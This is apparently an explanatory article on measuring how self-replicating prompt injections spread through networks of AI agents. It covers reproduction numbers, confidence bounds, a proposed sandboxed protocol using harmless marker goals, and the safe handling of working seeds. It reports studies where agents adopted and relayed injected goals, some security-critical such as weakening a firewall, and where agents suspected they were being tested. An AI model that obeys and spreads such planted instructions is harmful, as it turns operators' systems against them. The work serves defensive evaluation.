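A reproduction number above one does not guarantee sustained spread. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which examines the security of AI trading systems, models spread from one compromised agent as a branching process, in which chance determines how many of its contacts each host infects. If each host has two contacts and a 55 percent chance of infecting each one, about two thirds of outbreaks would die out by chance, usually within a few hops. One failed outbreak is weak evidence of safety, so researchers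 need to run many trials.

The same paper shows how a communication channel can matter more than a model's resistance. On a forum where every agent reads every post, each agent can reach all the others. The paper estimates that even the most resistant model it compared passes the threshold once the forum has more than ten agents. This is probably too pessimistic, because the estimate uses success rates for prompt injection in general, and an agent that obeys an injection may not pass it on. The calculation also covers only the early phase of spread, since infected agents on a forum all post to the same readers and soon run out of uninfected ones.

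Two studies could also report very different reproduction numbers for the same worm because they counted infections over different periods. Zhang and colleagues give a figure of 4.2 for AgentWorm on MiniMax-M2.5, which counts new infections per cycle. Their model assumes that owners clean only 5 percent of hosts per cycle, so an infection usually lasts many cycles. Over the whole infection, the equivalent numbers in their model range from 21 to 32, depending on the language model.

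In a population with several models, a single average can give the wrong answer about spread. Suppose half the agents run model A and half run model B, and each host meets two agents running each model. The table gives invented infection rates.

| Host runs | Infects an A agent | Infects a B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 5% |
| Model B | 30% | 2% |

The reproduction number for the whole population is about 1.25, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table after multiplying each rate by two contacts. Each A host infects 1.2 other A agents on average, which is enough for growth even if the prompt never reaches a B agent. Multiplying the average of the four rates, about 24 percent, by four contacts gives only 0.97, which wrongly implies that the outbreak will shrink. Researchers should therefore test every pairing of sender and receiver.

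### What can a clean result rule out?

Suppose 60 meetings produce no infections. If the true infection rate were 5 percent, a result this clean would occur about 4.6 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is therefore just under 5 percent. That sounds reassuring, but in a network where each agent meets 30 others, the reproduction number could still be about 1.5:

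30 × 0.05 = 1.5

To rule out growth in that network with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need to observe 89 meetings without an infection. The number required is about three times the number of agents each host will meet, so a forum with 1,000 readers would require about 3,000 meetings.

This calculation assumes that the meetings are independent. Sixty meetings with the same seed are evidence only about that seed, and another wording might succeed. *Share-Borne AI Virus* shows how much the result can depend on the search. Finding a prompt that spread well took 109 test runs and $1.71 in model calls for GPT-OSS-120B, but 4,002 runs and about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, about 20 percent of attempts were reaching a second hop, compared with about 10 percent for Luna at a similar stage.

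If they had stopped the Luna search at that point, the model would have looked resistant. They expect that a longer search would also succeed against Grok 4.6, but they haven't tested this. A result that shows no spread should therefore be reported with the number of seeds tried, the money spent and the method used to improve the seeds.

### A protocol with harmless goals

The following protocol is a proposal that combines parts of the published experiments with some additions. It is not an established standard.

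1. Choose marker goals that are harmless, unusual and open-ended, such as getting people interested in lighthouses. An agent that adopts such a goal has to work out for itself how to pursue it. Use several goals and wordings, and write down beforehand what counts as adoption.
2. Build a closed environment with no route to the internet or to real accounts. Before adding any seed, try to pass random strings across every boundary that is supposed to be closed.
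3. Give the agents realistic work, with deadlines, background messages and files from earlier sessions.
4. Run chains for every pairing of models, with at least 60 meetings per hop, to estimate infection rates and fidelity.
5. Run networks in several layouts, including direct messages, shared documents, a common channel and a team with one coordinator. Check whether the chain results predict what happens.
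6. Run control groups with the same models and tasks but no contact between agents.
7. Repeat the tests with and without each defence, and measure how much ordinary work the agents complete.
8. Restart some hosts, clear the memory of others, and keep the network running to see which ones catch the prompt again.
9. Report every hop separately, with the number of trials, the uncertainty and all failed runs.

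Wu and colleagues checked isolation by passing random markers between evaluation environments that were supposed to be separate. They first confirmed that the receiving environment couldn't already read the marker, and later that switching off its network blocked the transfer. Without both checks, a marker found there might have come by a different route.

The control group without contact helps separate transmission from independent discovery, which were hard to tell apart on OpenAI's message boards. If 40 percent of agents in contact with a host take up a goal and 25 percent of isolated agents do too, contact accounts for only 15 percentage points. With 60 agents in each group, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 32 points, so the result could be chance. An unusual goal makes the comparison much easier. If none of the 60 isolated agents mentions lighthouses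 and 24 of the 60 agents in contact with a host do, chance is not a plausible explanation.

Another control group should hear about lighthouses from an agent that doesn't ask anyone to pass the idea on. Some agents may repeat any interesting topic, and this group would show how much the request to pass it on increases the spread. The control groups also help check the judge. If it labels isolated agents as infected, people can read those cases to see whether the agents came up with the goal on their own or the judge made a mistake.

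Reporting the infection rate separately for each hop shows whether spread weakens after the early hops, which a combined rate can hide. Suppose 33 of 60 meetings at one hop lead to an infection, a rate of 55 percent. The 95 percent interval is about 42 to 68 percent, so the number of fresh agents each host must meet for an outbreak to grow is between about 1.5 and 2.4. A developer whose agents each meet two fresh agents can't tell from this result whether an outbreak would grow.

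A harmless goal probably spreads more easily than a harmful one. When *Share-Borne AI Virus* repeated its main tests with only security-critical goals, such as weakening a firewall, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna runs with at least one infection fell from 80 to 56 percent. The effect was smaller for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the share of assistants with the goal fell from 98 to 91 percent. Harmless marker goals therefore suit a cautious safety test, but their spread doesn't prove that the same agents would pass on an instruction to steal data.

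Tests of defences should include seed prompts revised to get past them, like the prompts that beat Lee and Tiwari's message marking. Measuring how well the agents do ordinary work would reveal side effects, such as the refusals of harmless requests that Peigné and colleagues found.

### Cost, test awareness and safe handling

Model calls need not make such a test expensive. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each search run cost about 5 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna and 10 cents for Grok 4.6. Five models give 25 pairings of sender and receiver. Testing each pairing in three layouts, with and without a defence, 60 times each, would take 9,000 runs:

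25 × 3 × 2 × 60 = 9,000

At those rates, the runs would cost about $450 to $930. This excludes the cost of searching for seeds, running the judge and paying people to check the judge's labels. Larger networks with longer tasks would cost much more. A developer could save money by running all the chains first and building networks only for the pairings that come near the threshold.

Models may also notice that they are being tested, as some did in *RepliBench*. In *Mind Viruses*, one agent that had received a warning told another that the suspicious message might have been a systems test. Such suspicion could bias the results in either direction, because an agent may refuse the message or play along if nothing seems to be at stake. Giving agents realistic work removes some of the clues. Researchers could also tell one group that it is in a test and compare its infection rate with the other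 groups' rates. If the informed group is much harder to infect, unspoken suspicion may be lowering the rates in the other groups too. Counting the agents that mention a test is useful but would miss those that suspect one without writing it down.

A seed that works is dangerous even if its goal is harmless, because someone could replace that goal with an instruction to steal data. *Share-Borne AI Virus* includes only its prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, an older model that is not widely used for agents, and the others are available to researchers on request. Papadopoulos and colleagues published their action seeds in full. Publishing seeds makes the results easier to check but also gives attackers a starting point.

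A reasonable compromise is to publish the design, infection rates and control results, and to share working seeds only with people who need them to repeat the test. Researchers can also write seeds that depend on a tool found only in the closed environment, so a leaked copy would be less likely to work elsewhere. Transcripts need the same care because they contain the seeds and could end up in the training data of later models.

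### Which results should count as a warning?

The level of concern should depend on the reproduction number in the layout the developer plans to use, and on how uncertain that number is. The responses below are suggestions.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The upper bound is below one even without defences | Retest when the models, harness or number of contacts changes |
| The interval includes one | Run more trials, and limit contacts until the answer is clear |
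| The lower bound is above one without defences, but the upper bound is below one with them | Connect the agents only with the defences on, and check that they stay on |
| The lower bound is above one even with defences | Do not connect the agents |

Two findings should raise the level whatever the overall reproduction number is. One is a goal with a reproduction number above one, because the outbreak would keep directing agents towards the same end as it grew. The other is a spreading instruction that nobody planted in the network and that reaches a second hop. One confirmed case would show that an outbreak can start without an attacker, and developers should find out how it began before they run more agents.

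An attack with a reproduction number below one can still infect many agents. If the reproduction number stays at 0.8, an attacker who directly infects 1,000 agents would infect about 5,000 in total (1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8)) before the outbreaks die out. Developers whose agents read a lot of text from strangers should therefore set a limit on the expected total number of infected agents as well as on the reproduction number.
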